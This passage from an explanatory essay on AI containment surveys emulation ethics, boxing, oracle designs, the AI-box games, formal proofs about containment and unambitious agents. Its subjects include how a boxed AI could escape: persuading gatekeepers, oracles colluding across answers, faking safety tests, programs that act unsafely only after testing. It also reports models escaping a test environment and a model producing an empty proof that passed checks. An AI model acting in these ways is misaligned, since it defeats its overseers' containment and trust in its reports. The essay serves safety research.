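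Enhancing an emulated person is riskier still, because if a small chemical change can alter someone's personality, making them far more intelligent could alter it much more. djbinder thinks such changes would be easier to interpret in an artificial system whose design the developers control.

Even a perfect copy of a person might not deserve more trust than other AI. Developers can look inside a language model, test it millions of times and shape its behaviour through training. Benson-Tilsen's case for emulation is that people already know roughly what values human successors will have, because they are human, while giving a new kind of mind good values is an unsolved problem. This knowledge is a real advantage, but it comes from experience with people who age, sleep, depend on others and cannot copy themselves. An emulated researcher who could run a thousand copies of themselves and edit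 their own mind would be in a position no human has been in.

One commenter on Benson-Tilsen's post argued that enhanced emulations would create extreme inequality, and that very unequal societies have rarely treated their weaker members well. Benson-Tilsen accepts that power might corrupt an emulated person but thinks the risk is worth taking if the alternative is a high chance of extinction. An emulation that cost $40,000 an hour and ran at five times human speed could not easily take over anything. Making emulations cheaper and faster would make them useful, but also more dangerous.

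### What people would owe an emulation

The usual response to an untrustworthy program is to confine it, monitor it and delete it if it misbehaves. Doing this to an emulated human might mean imprisoning and killing a person. Sandberg raised such problems in a 2014 paper, which the news article *Can software suffer?* (2014) describes.

*AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) illustrates the problem with the story of Emma, an emulation that a company builds in 2080 from brain scans of thousands of volunteers. Emma spends the equivalent of millions of years in confused states like dreams or psychosis before she can think clearly. Her makers then test her goals, often letting her believe she has escaped into the real world. When she makes a choice they dislike, they erase her memory and adjust her brain. They copy her, delete most of the copies, and finally rent her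 out to do office work.

Bradley and Saad list ten ways the company probably wrongs her. It creates her for its own purposes, destroys her copies, makes her suffer, deceives her, brainwashes her, watches her constantly, exploits her labour, confines her, stunts her abilities and gives her no political voice. Several of these are standard safety methods. Confinement is boxing, stunting is capability limiting, and honeypots rely on deception. Bradley and Saad wrote about alignment because it is the leading approach to AI safety, but their argument applies at least as strongly to capability control.

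They do not need to assume that Emma is conscious. They think it is reasonable to give at least a 50 per cent probability to her being conscious and having interests that matter morally, and unreasonable to give less than 1 per cent to her interests mattering as much as an ordinary person's. One stage of her testing lasts ten billion years of subjective time, spread over many copies. Even at 1 per cent, the expected mistreatment is equivalent to mistreating an ordinary person for 100 million years.

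That total depends on very cheap computing. At $8,000 per hour of thought, the lowest price implied by djbinder's central figure, ten billion years would cost about 7 × 10<sup>17</sup> dollars, thousands of times what the world economy produces in a year. But the objection doesn't depend on the total, because a laboratory that ran one copy for ten hours and then deleted it would still have to explain why this was not killing someone.

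The company might say that a less scrupulous rival would have treated Emma worse. Bradley and Saad answer that if every company reasons this way, each helps to create the race it fears. The company might instead try to make up for her suffering with pleasure, but a kindness does not usually cancel a wrong, and it cannot compensate copies that no longer exist. Or it might design her to want the work, but nobody could give her that desire in advance, so the company would have to instil it through the same manipulative training it was trying to justify.

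A volunteer's consent would help more. A safety researcher who chose to be scanned could agree beforehand to confinement, monitoring and short runs, which Emma never did. But each copy could change its mind after waking, and a laboratory that let copies withdraw would have to decide what to do with them. Keeping each one running would cost $40,000 an hour. Storing its saved state would be much cheaper, but the copy might reasonably object to being paused for ever.

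Bradley and Saad extend the argument to future AI systems that are not emulations. They imagine one with senses, a body, lasting memory and a central "workspace" that shares information among its parts. A leading theory links consciousness to such a workspace. Some philosophers hold that only living things can be conscious, but Bradley and Saad find the evidence for this weak. According to *The problem of artificial suffering*, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger argues for a global moratorium on creating such systems because conscious machines could bring about an explosion of suffering.

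The more faithfully an emulation reproduces a person, the more reason there is to trust it, but the harder it is to justify boxing it. Boxing a chess program doesn't raise this moral problem, because the program shows no serious sign of having interests. Making an emulation less human would reduce the chance of wronging it in familiar ways, but would also remove the main argument for using it.

### What a long halt would change

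Most of the difficulties with timing and cost come from competition with other AI. If the world stopped developing more powerful AI, emulated people would not have to be cheaper or cleverer than the next model, and researchers would have time to measure slow changes in neurons and watch emulated animals for years. djbinder therefore sees a global halt as the best case for emulation, and tries to estimate how much early investment would be worth if one happened.

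Suppose the halt has the same chance *h* of collapsing each month, an emulation takes *T* months to build, and investment makes it ready Δ months earlier. The investment matters only if the halt ends during the months it saved. The probability of this is roughly

*h* × Δ × e<sup>−*hT*</sup>,

which is highest when *h* = 1/*T*, where it equals Δ/(e*T*). A very stable halt would last long enough anyway, and a very unstable one would collapse before any emulation was ready.

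djbinder assumes that AGI already exists when the halt begins and does most of the work, so that *T* is 12 months and an earlier investment of $100 million saves only 0.3 months. The maximum is then about 0.9 per cent, which djbinder lowers to 0.3 per cent because the timing is unlikely to be ideal. The estimate also includes a 10 per cent chance that emulations would be useful at all, a 10 per cent chance of a halt in that case, and a generous reduction of 10 percentage points in the risk of catastrophe if the emulations arrive in time. Multiplying these together gives a reduction in risk of about three in a million. The probabilities are guesses, but some of them would have to be far too low for the investment to look attractive.

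The calculation would be different for a halt that started before AGI. Emulation might take 25 years instead of one, and a large research programme might shorten that by two years. The formula then gives a maximum of about 3 per cent. The need for the halt to last for decades matters much more. If it did last that long, emulated people might be the most capable minds available when it ended.

The terms of the halt would matter as well as its length. In Bradley and Saad's story, governments ban AI models above a certain level but exempt brain emulation, so companies rush to build Emma. Benson-Tilsen would regard the exemption as a loophole, since in his view emulation research is AGI research. He allows one exception, for a case in which another group has already discovered the brain's learning algorithms but has not yet turned them into a dangerous AI. An emulation project would then have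 few secrets left to leak, and trying to finish first might be worth the risk.

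## Boxing: confining an AI system and still getting use from it

Most boxing proposals concern machines that there is little reason to regard as people, though boxing an emulated person might wrong that person. In the simplest version of boxing, the machine runs on a sealed computer and its makers ask it for useful outputs such as a forecast or a drug design.

### What may cross the boundary

A boxed system can affect the outside world in three ways: it can act physically, for instance by moving a robot arm; it can reach other computers through a network; and it can produce information that people act on. Builders can close off most of the first two by leaving out motors and network cables, but some information has to come out for anyone to use the system. If engineers build whatever bridges a boxed system designs, for example, it still has a large effect on the landscape.

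In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers imagined creating AI systems inside a simulated world from which no information could leak. He concluded that a perfect seal would make the exercise pointless, because the makers would have to watch the simulation to learn anything from it, and that would be a leak. Watching could also be dangerous, because a very intelligent system that knew about its observers could behave in whatever way would make them want to release it. Chalmers therefore thought that a box should limit what goes in as well as what comes out, so that nobody talks to the system or gives it information about people. This would rule out today's language models, which learn from human writing.

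Builders have to decide how much to let through, in what form and to whom. Ordinary software security, such as sandboxing, deals with only part of this. A sandbox is a program that restricts what another program can do on the same computer. Web browsers use one to stop a malicious page from reading the user's files. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, describes sandboxes as a digital separation and contrasts them with the "air gap" common in nuclear power plants, where engineers physically disconnect important systems from the internet. A sandbox can block a forbidden file or connection, but it cannot detect whether a permitted sentence will mislead its reader.

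Sandboxes also have flaws. In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) report that every major sandboxing product whose security record they checked had had a critical flaw discovered within the previous two years. An air gap is stronger but doesn't protect the equipment on the system's side of it. Even without internet access, a system that could tamper with its own monitoring might pass a safety test by falsifying the results.

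Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, lists boxing and switching a system off as separate kinds of capability control. A box restricts a system while it runs, whereas an off switch helps only after somebody has noticed a problem, and it cannot undo what the system has already done. Each works better with the other. A system that cannot get out of its box cannot copy itself to a place the switch doesn't reach, and Babcock and his co-authors suggest that walls inside the box could stop a system from disabling its tripwires or learning what they are.

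### The reader as the weak point

Suppose an AI system is perfectly confined and can only answer questions, which makes it an oracle. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) analysed ways to control an oracle and found considerable difficulties even in this case. The main one is that its answers can influence the people who read them. An oracle might pretend to be benevolent, offer bribes, make threats, or give answers that look harmless but eventually lead somebody to release it.

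*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) turns this into a simple model. An oracle chooses one output from a long list. At least one output would lead to its release, which brings the highest possible reward. Any reward-maximising system clever enough to find that output will choose it. These assumptions are deliberately pessimistic, because a design that is safe under them should also be safe with a weaker or less hostile system. Nobody knows whether such an output exists when the reader is careful.

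Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, tried to find out by playing the AI himself. In 2002 he began a series of role-plays with people who believed that a box would work and could not imagine being talked into opening it. The other person played the gatekeeper, who alone could release the AI. They typed to each other in a private chat for at least two hours. If the gatekeeper had not released the AI by the end, Yudkowsky paid $10 in the first game and $20 in the second.

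After those two games he wrote down a full set of rules. The AI player may lie and may promise anything within the story, but may not offer real money or make real threats. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words that release the AI does not count, because the gatekeeper must knowingly decide to let it out. The gatekeeper has to keep talking but can refuse for any reason or none, and may drop out of character. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can claim to hand one over, and both players treat it as real. Neither player may reveal anything about the conversation except the result.

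Yudkowsky won both games. He later played three more for much higher stakes, after people began offering him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them. He won the first, lost the other two and then stopped, partly because he disliked how he behaved when he was losing. The gatekeeper who lost the high-stakes game later reported having intended to be indifferent to the money, and suspected that Yudkowsky could not beat anyone with a serious reason to win.

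Three wins in five games are very little evidence. The gatekeepers were not a random sample, and the same person played the AI in every game. Even with a random sample, the true success rate could plausibly lie anywhere between about 15 and 95 per cent. Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

The secrecy makes them even harder to interpret. Yudkowsky withholds the transcripts because he thinks anyone who read a winning argument would say it would not have worked on them, and would go on feeling safe. But without the transcripts, nobody else can examine what persuaded the gatekeepers, or whether it would work outside a game. One critic added that outsiders cannot rule out that a gatekeeper merely agreed to report a defeat.

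Other people have since played the game, with mixed results. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes one gatekeeper's defeat, and Tuxedage reports one win in each role in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*. A surprising defeat makes a better story than two hours of refusals, so published accounts probably overrepresent wins by the AI.

It is also unclear whether real gatekeepers would be easier or harder to persuade than those in the game. A player who gives in loses a little money and some pride, while releasing a dangerous machine could kill people, so real gatekeepers should resist harder. They could also consult colleagues, which the game's rules forbid. But a real machine might offer a cure that works, and it would have far longer than two hours to find the right argument. The role-plays suggest only that a confident person's promise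 never to open the box is a poor safeguard; they do not establish that a machine could persuade every gatekeeper.

Controlled experiments with language models give better evidence about persuasion in general. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled studies that compared models with human persuaders and found almost no difference on average (0.02 of a standard deviation). The results varied with the model, the topic and the form of the conversation. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) reports that leading models could outperform human persuaders even when the humans had a financial incentive to succeed. The models' advantage shrank over repeated conversations as people discovered that the AI was unreliable.

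Readers may also trust an AI that is misleading them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), researchers told models that they could lie and had them argue for or against conspiracy theories. The models substantially changed participants' beliefs in both directions. Participants whose AI argued for a conspiracy rated it as more informative than the other participants rated theirs, and they reported more trust in AI. Later corrections reversed the effect, and telling a model to give only accurate information made it much less effective at spreading false beliefs. A laboratory that boxes an AI out of distrust could not count on it to follow that instruction.

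None of these experiments involved trained staff with orders to keep a machine confined, and it is easier to change someone's opinion than to make them break a rule. Still, one person reading unlimited text is a weak barrier, and a laboratory could easily strengthen it. It could deny the people who read the answers the power to open the box, and require those who have that power to act together, after hearing from someone who has not talked to the machine. Armstrong and O'Rourke redesign the oracle itself, either by making its messages too short to persuade anyone or by removing its incentive to persuade.

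### Choosing from a fixed list

Their low-bandwidth oracle can only pick an answer from a list that people have checked in advance. A choice from *n* equally likely options conveys log<sub>2</sub> *n* bits of information, because one bit can distinguish two options and each further bit doubles that number. Ten bits can pick out one of 1,024 options, so a choice from 1,000 carries slightly less, about 9.97 bits.

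A page of English has about 3,000 characters. At roughly one bit each, a common estimate for ordinary prose, the page carries 3,000 bits, so the oracle could choose from about 10<sup>903</sup> different pages. Nobody could check them all for manipulation, but a small team could check 1,000 short answers in a week.

A short answer can still be dangerous. A one-bit "yes" could start a war if a general has asked whether an incoming missile is real. The checkers have to consider what people would do with each answer on the list, and assume that the oracle will give the worst one.

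Suppose the list contains 1,000 companies and the question is which company's shares will do best next week. The operators read the answer, wait a week and rank all the companies by performance. If the oracle's choice comes in at rank *r*, its reward is

(1,000 − *r*) / 999.

The best share earns 1, the worst earns 0 and the hundredth best earns about 0.90. This reward encourages the oracle to choose well, and the oracle cannot use wording to increase its reward because it does not control the wording.

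But people know the answer before the week begins. If investors trust the oracle, the share price of the company it names may rise because they rush to buy. The oracle could then earn the full reward by naming any company that its announcement would push to the top. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore restrict the oracle to questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not anybody hears it. For example, it could be asked which of 1,000 drug molecules binds most strongly to a protein, because announcing the answer doesn't change how strongly they bind.

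Some useful questions have no obvious measure of success. If a charity funds the research project an oracle recommends, it cannot easily tell whether another project would have done better. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest also funding a randomly chosen project, then rewarding the oracle according to how much better its recommendation turned out. People could judge this themselves without writing down any criteria, and a capable enough oracle would work out what they were looking for. This makes the oracle much more useful, but it also means the oracle is learning what people want, which boxing was supposed to make unnecessary.

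The limit on information also fails if the oracle can plan across several answers. Twenty choices from the same list carry about 200 bits, enough for a short message to anyone who knows the code. The oracle must therefore be rewarded for each answer separately and have nothing to gain from later ones.

Using several oracles does not solve this by itself. Suppose the checkers trust messages of up to five bits, which allow 32 answers, but the question has 1,024 possible answers. They could ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second half. They have checked the 32 messages each oracle can send, but not the 32 × 32 = 1,024 combinations the two can send together. If both oracles would benefit from release, each could supply half of a dangerous message. The method is safe only if the operators can verify and reward the first half before they ask for the second.

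### Scoring the answers that nobody reads

A counterfactual oracle can give answers of any length, because its safety comes from how people score it. They occasionally hide an answer from everyone, which Armstrong and O'Rourke call an erasure, and only the hidden answers can earn a reward.

Their experiment uses a fictional company that will make a profit of 6 if nobody publishes a forecast. Investors and customers react to any forecast they see, so the profit becomes 70 per cent of what it would have been plus 60 per cent of the forecast. If they see a forecast of 6, the profit is 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8.

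An ordinary oracle is scored on accuracy after people have read its answer. A forecast of 6 would be inaccurate, because the profit would then be 7.8. A forecast of 7.8 would also be wrong, because it would raise the profit to 8.88. The only forecast that comes true is 10.5, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The reward for accuracy thus leads the oracle to raise the company's profit by three quarters, even if it has no interest in the company.

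With a counterfactual oracle, the forecast goes as follows:

1. The operators ask for the company's profit and specify which published figure will settle the question.
2. The oracle gives its forecast *o*, which goes into a sealed store.
3. A random device orders an erasure with, say, 1 per cent probability. The oracle cannot know the result when it answers.
4. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the forecast. An automatic system waits for the real profit *F* and pays the oracle a reward of, for example, 100 − (*F* − *o*)<sup>2</sup>.
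5. If there is no erasure, the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of 0, and only then read the forecast.

The oracle's expected reward is therefore

0.01 × (100 − (6 − *o*)<sup>2</sup>) + 0.99 × 0.

A forecast of 6 scores 1.00 on average, while a forecast of 10.5 scores 0.80. If the oracle thought profits of 4 and 8 equally likely, 6 would still be its best answer, because the average squared error is smallest when the forecast equals the expected value. Scores with this property are called proper scoring rules.

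| | Forecast | Profit if nobody reads it | Profit if people read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary oracle | 10.5 | 6 | 10.5 |
| Counterfactual oracle | 6 | 6 | 7.8 |

The oracle has no motive to steer its readers because steering them cannot change its reward. If people read the answer, the reward is 0 whatever they do next, even if they open the box. The reward depends on the answer only when nobody reads it. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) reaches the same conclusion using a causal diagram, in which nothing that happens in the world where people read the answer influences the oracle's reward.

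Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network this way on 26 fictional companies. Its error fell to zero on erased forecasts but not on published ones, because the profits of companies with published forecasts were 30 per cent higher than it had predicted. The design gives up some accuracy about the real future to avoid influencing it.

A counterfactual oracle is useful for warnings because it predicts what will happen if nobody is warned. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks hope to stop the prediction from coming true. If the oracle predicts that a flood will drown a hundred people, the town can move them to higher ground. The paper also describes a variant in which answers are erased only in the model the system uses for planning, so no real answers are lost.

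The oracle cannot predict what will happen once people have read its answer and acted on it, though this is often what they most want to know. It also cannot answer questions that an automatic system has no way of scoring, such as whether a law is just. Armstrong reminded people of this in 2019, when he offered $1,000 in prizes for good questions to put to an oracle. A question about a new medical treatment works only if doctors test the treatment whenever an erasure occurs. A question about the climate in fifty years could not be scored until then.

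Some questions become answerable if people commit to running an experiment. *Contest*, the announcement of Armstrong's prizes, gives the example of choosing a research team. The oracle names the team it predicts will beat its rivals most consistently. If an erasure occurs, the funder picks two teams at random, supports them for a year and compares them. Some of the best entries suggested using an oracle to predict the results of difficult human work. A laboratory might ask what its engineers would design after a year's work, and have them do that work only if an erasure occurred.

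The scored answers are the oracle's only source of feedback. A reply in the discussion of *Problems with counterfactual oracles* compares the scored answers to training sessions and the published answers to ordinary use, when the system does not learn. At an erasure rate of 1 per cent, 500 scored forecasts would require about 50,000 questions. A higher rate would speed up learning but erase more of the answers.

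The oracle must also be the only one of its kind answering the question. If the operators respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle, the first can anticipate this and predict a world in which people read the second oracle's forecast. The same could happen if a rival laboratory had its own oracle and used separate random draws. The two forecasts could then influence each other, which the design was supposed to prevent.

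A more basic limitation is that the argument covers only a system that cares solely about its reward. If training gave the oracle some other goal, such as escaping, it could still put a manipulative message in an answer and accept a lower score in the rare event of an erasure. The counterfactual oracle is therefore partly a form of motivation selection. The low-bandwidth oracle depends less on the system's motives, because every answer on a well-checked list is tolerable even if a hostile system picks it, but it can convey far less information.

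### What a box can do for weaker systems

Boxing looks much more promising for systems that cannot outwit the people confining them. Chalmers thought that confining a superintelligence would almost certainly fail, but that there could well be a period in which people could study early systems without giving them any control over the world. A program that sometimes deletes the wrong files does no harm in a box that holds only copies. Because the program does not search for ways out of the box, the box only has to withstand accidents.

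OpenAI (2026) disclosed in July 2026 that models under test had left a closed environment and attacked another company. Boxes can therefore fail to contain models far weaker than the superintelligence discussed in the early arguments, and a laboratory has to match the strength of the box to what the model can do.

Babcock and his co-authors recommend building a box from several different kinds of barrier, so that a single flaw does not defeat them all, and adding tripwires to detect a breach. If three barriers each had a 10 per cent chance of failing, and the failures were independent, all three would fail one time in a thousand. A capable system that searched for weaknesses would make the failures less independent, because the skill that defeated one barrier would help with the next. The box also has to be convenient. If it does not work with researchers' usual tools, a researcher may eventually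 disable part of it to get an experiment done.

Babcock and his co-authors regard containment mainly as a way to test systems, and say it is not a long-term solution. Developers rarely get complicated software right at the first attempt, so they need somewhere to run an AI whose goals may be wrong while they look for the mistakes. Babcock and his co-authors particularly want to use boxes to develop systems that do not resist correction, and to develop value learning, which Turchin hoped boxing might replace.

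A box lets developers repeat a test from the same saved state, change one thing at a time and offer the system temptations that would be too dangerous outside. If a system behaves well in 300 independent tests, they can be about 95 per cent confident that it misbehaves in fewer than 1 per cent of similar situations, because a system with a 1 per cent failure rate would pass all 300 only about 5 per cent of the time. That confidence does not extend to release, which is a different situation, and a system that recognises a test may behave well only until the test is over. Chalmers suggested opening the box in stages, starting with limited communication and allowing physical equipment and access to the system's own code much later. Each stage lets developers see how the system behaves with slightly more freedom while they can still take that freedom away.

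## Can containment be proved safe?

If a boxed system passes 300 tests, developers learn how it behaves in similar situations. A mathematical proof could cover every situation, as long as its assumptions held. In the best-known paper on the subject, *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) argue that total containment of a superintelligence is impossible in principle. But their theorem is narrower than the title suggests, and other researchers have proved that certain boxes work, though those proofs depend heavily on their assumptions.

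### From halting to harm

Some computer programs finish and others run for ever. The halting problem is to find a single method for determining which will happen, for every program and every input. Running the program isn't enough, because one that is still going after a year might finish a second later. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such method exists. Suppose there were one, called *Halt*. A programmer could then write a program that runs *Halt* on the program's own code. If the program is written to loop for ever when *Halt* predicts that it will finish, and to finish when *Halt* predicts that it will loop, *Halt* is wrong either way.

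Alfonseca and colleagues use Turing's result to show that nobody can build a perfect harm-checker:

1. Suppose a harm-checker exists. Given any program and its input, it always reaches an answer, and it is always right about whether running the program would harm people.
2. Take any computation *T* with any input *I*.
3. Write a new program, *HaltHarm*, that runs *T* on *I* without affecting anything outside the computer. If *T* finishes, *HaltHarm* then does something that harms people.
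4. *HaltHarm* therefore harms people if *T* finishes, and harms nobody if *T* runs for ever.
5. Give the code of *HaltHarm* to the checker, without running it. The answer "harmful" means that *T* finishes, and "harmless" means that it never does.
6. The checker would thus solve the halting problem for every *T* and *I*. Turing proved that this is impossible, so the checker cannot exist.

To apply this to a superintelligence, they assume that such a machine could run any computation and that at least one of its possible actions harms people. They call a machine "containable" if some control strategy stops it whenever there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. This definition is unusual because it excludes a box that blocks every action, which would be perfectly safe but would block harmless actions too. The theorem rules out perfectly separating harmful actions from harmless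 ones, but most builders of boxes want less than that.

In a 2016 draft, Alfonseca and colleagues called containment impossible. In the published version, they changed this to "total containment" and added that approximate checkers could make the error rate as small as anyone likes, though never zero. IMDEA Networks, one co-author's institute, announced the result in *The challenge of controlling a Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence* as showing that "it would not be possible to control a superintelligent AI", which does not follow from the result.

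### Particular programs can be safe

The following program has two lines:

```
print "I am not dangerous"
stop
```

This example comes from CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), a reply by a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk. The program is plainly safe, and anyone who can read it can prove this. *HaltHarm* also has two lines:

```
run T on I
harm people
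```

*HaltHarm* contains a harmful instruction and an unknown computation that determines whether the program ever reaches it. Turing's theorem rules out any single method that works for all programs, but developers only need to know about the program they plan to run. CSER compares this to mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof.

One of Alfonseca and colleagues' own examples now supports this reply. They compare containment to an undecidable problem about "busy beavers", which are tiny idealised computers that write as many symbols as possible before halting. When they published, about 40 machines with five internal states seemed to run for ever, but nobody had proved it. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled the question for all five-state machines with a computer-checked proof, even though no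 single method works for machines of every size.

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program does what its designers intended. Alfonseca and colleagues expect it to be of little use for superintelligence because it works only for restricted kinds of program, such as those that schedule trains. A machine that helps with epidemics or climate change would need a general programming language and detailed information about the world. CSER answers that developers could still build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs, because the problems people want solved are not arbitrary.

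CSER's suggestion would make today's AI agents less useful, since part of their value comes from writing and running their own code. But a system can run any computation and still be safe if the computation is not connected to anything harmful. A computer with no network connection can run any program without sending an email, and nobody has to analyse the program to know this. Alfonseca and colleagues rely on the same fact in their proof, because *HaltHarm* has to run *T* in isolation without hurting anyone.

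Developers can therefore get around the theorem either by running only programs that they can prove safe, or by leaving the programs unanalysed and controlling which of their actions reach the outside world.

### Some safe programs will always be refused

A policy of running only programs proven safe will always refuse some safe ones, as Pérez-Acle (2026) proved in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*. The theorem concerns a checker that reads programs written by an AI and approves those that will never perform a forbidden action, such as opening a safe. The checker follows a finite rulebook of any length, and every approval needs a certificate, which is evidence that a computer can check in finite time. The search for a certificate can take as long as needed.

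This checker has an easier job than the one Alfonseca and colleagues ruled out, because it never has to give an answer for an unsafe program. It still cannot approve every safe program without also approving an unsafe one. Suppose it could. To find out whether a computation *T* finishes, someone could write a program that runs *T* and then does something unsafe. They would run *T* on its own while searching for a certificate that the new program is safe. If *T* finishes, they will see that it does. If it never finishes, the new program is safe, so the search will find a certificate. Either way, they would learn whether *T* finishes, which would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

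Pérez-Acle gives a short program whose safety depends on Goldbach's conjecture, the unproved claim that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. The program checks the even numbers in order and opens the safe if it finds an exception, so it never opens the safe if the conjecture is true. Nobody has found an exception below 4 × 10<sup>18</sup>, so the program would pass every test that anyone could run, but no rulebook could certify it without a proof of the conjecture.

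The theorem depends on three assumptions:

- The AI can write its programs in a language that can express any computation, with no limit on time or memory.
- The rule concerns what a program visibly does, not how its code is written.
- Every approval requires a certificate that a computer can check.

The second assumption matters because rules about code can be easy to check. For example, a checker could refuse every program that contains the instruction to open the safe. This would keep the safe closed, but the checker would also refuse the Goldbach program, which is probably harmless.

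Dropping the first assumption makes the question answerable, but a checker that is always right can still be slow. If programs may run for only an hour, a checker can run each one in a sandbox for an hour and watch what it does. No checker that is always right can be much faster than this on every program, because a program can run the checker on its own code and then do the opposite of the verdict. Limiting memory instead of time also makes the question answerable, but a program with *m* bits of memory can be in 2<sup>*m*</sup> different states, and on some programs a correct checker needs roughly that many steps. For 300 bits, this is about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup> steps.

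Most programs are easier to check than this. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6 per cent were unsafe. Among the longest programs, watching each one for eight steps missed 30 per cent of the unsafe ones, but watching for 128 steps missed none. However, a boxed AI trying to escape would not write random programs, and it could easily write one that did nothing unsafe until step 129.

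One can even write a safe program that a given sound rulebook cannot certify. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety and opens the safe if it finds one. A certificate would therefore make the program unsafe, so a sound rulebook cannot issue one. The search never succeeds, the safe stays closed, and the program is safe. It is only slightly longer than the rulebook's own checking program.

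A checker that rejects some safe programs makes a box less useful but no less secure. Pérez-Acle shows that a checker can meet all its requirements if its approved list includes every program it must admit and no unsafe ones. For instance, it could admit all two-instruction programs that load a number and return it, which it can recognise by their form. Linux similarly runs small extension programs, called eBPF programs, only if its verifier can prove them safe. An AI in such a box has to write programs that the checker can verify.

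### Verifying the guard instead of the AI

Suppose *HaltHarm* runs in a box whose only exit is a guard, a small program that examines each requested action and refuses the harmful ones. Nobody knows whether *HaltHarm* will ever request a harmful action, but the guard does not have to predict this, because it would refuse any such request. The guard is also a program, but its designers can keep it simple enough to prove properties of its behavior.

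*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) gives a proof of containment for PocketFlow, a small framework for AI agents. Such a framework is software that turns a language model's output into actions, such as opening a file. The proof assumes that the model may request any action on the framework's list at any time, so the guarantee holds whether the model is aligned or hostile, and however capable it becomes.

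Researchers verified that an agent running in PocketFlow can read files only in a chosen folder, use only approved tools, and take at most a set number of steps. If the agent requests a password file from another folder, the framework blocks the request. A long, cleverly ordered series of such requests would also fail, because each one has to pass the same check.

The proof uses two descriptions of the framework. One is abstract and simple, and the other follows the working software in detail. Moon and Varshney show that:

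1. the abstract version never breaks the rules, whatever requests arrive;
2. the two versions start in matching states;
3. whenever the detailed version takes a step, the abstract version can take a matching step in response to the same request, and the two end in matching states again;
4. if the abstract step obeys the rules, so does the detailed one.

It follows, step by step, that the detailed version never breaks the rules either. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, confirmed every part of the argument and then translated the verified code into Python, the language PocketFlow runs in.

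The most important assumption is that every effect the AI can have on the outside world passes through the verified layer. Moon and Varshney call this assumption "effect exclusivity". If the agent can also run Python code directly, or exploit a fault in the operating system, it can bypass the layer. The list of permitted actions matters just as much, because a proof that the agent uses only approved tools guarantees very little if one of those tools can run any command on the computer.

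A proof can also be correct but empty. Moon and Varshney had Claude models write the specifications and proofs for two agent workflows. In one version of the experiment, the model had seen the software before it wrote the safety rule, and the template for the rule did not fit the workflow. The model left the relevant record of actions blank, so the rule held for every entry because there were none. The proof passed all three automatic quality checks, so a person still has to make sure that the rule covers the actions it should.

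Other researchers are trying to verify the layers around this one. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) deals with skills, add-ons that give an agent new abilities. A computer checks that each skill uses only its declared powers, while people decide whether the skill should exist. *Mythos and the Unverified Cage* (2026) describes a way to check the sandbox underneath for certain kinds of arithmetic error. This is much less than a full proof of correctness. Such proofs are possible even for complicated software, since researchers have verified an entire operating-system kernel, seL4.

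### An agent with nothing to gain outside

Moon and Varshney's proof holds regardless of the AI's goals. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2020) combine a box with a goal that escaping would not help the AI achieve. They designed what they believe is the first algorithm for general intelligence that, in the long run, does not seek power over the world.

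Cohen and colleagues imagine the agent running on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives it a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. Each episode has a fixed number of steps. The operator can open the door at any time, but this ends the episode, and the agent gets no reward for any remaining steps. The agent chooses actions to maximize its reward in the current episode, without regard to later ones.

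Suppose an episode has ten steps and the agent earns 0.7 a step by doing its work. After four steps it has 2.8 and can expect to finish with 7. If it now persuades the operator to go out and seize a power station, opening the door ends the episode and leaves the agent with 2.8. Nothing the operator does outside can increase that total. The agent could wait until the last step to persuade the operator, when it would lose no reward by doing so, but it would still gain none. Human gatekeepers are a weak barrier because an AI may have a strong motive to win them over, and this design removes that motive.

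But the agent has to learn how its rewards work, and it might draw the wrong conclusion. The computer stores each reward in its memory, so the agent could believe that its reward is the number the operator typed or whatever number the memory ends up holding. If nobody has ever altered the memory, both beliefs fit all the evidence. An agent that held the second belief would have a reason to trick the operator into getting someone to change the number once the operator is outside.

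Cohen and colleagues therefore make the agent favour beliefs that need little memory during an episode. Each possible belief about the world is a program with ℓ units of memory to use while an episode is under way, and as much as it needs between episodes. Other things being equal, its starting probability is proportional to

*β*<sup>ℓ</sup>, where 0 < *β* < 1.

A belief that outside events affect the current reward has to track the outside world during the episode, which should take extra memory. If *β* is 0.5 and the belief needs 20 extra units, it starts out about a million times less likely. A smaller *β* increases the penalty.

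Their main safety theorem is that, with a severe enough penalty, the agent will almost certainly settle for good on beliefs that give it no reason to influence the outside world. They also prove that it will eventually earn at least as much reward as a human mentor, whom it consults less and less often. The safety theorem assumes that:

- the agent's possible beliefs include a true description of the world and of how the mentor behaves;
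- any sufficiently accurate belief on which outside events affect the current reward needs more memory than the true one;
- nobody has tampered with the computer;
- no information leaves the room before the episode ends.

The agent cannot be built as described, because the first assumption requires it to simulate the entire world along with many alternatives. Cohen and colleagues offer the agent as a theoretical model whose features designers might copy in a practical system.

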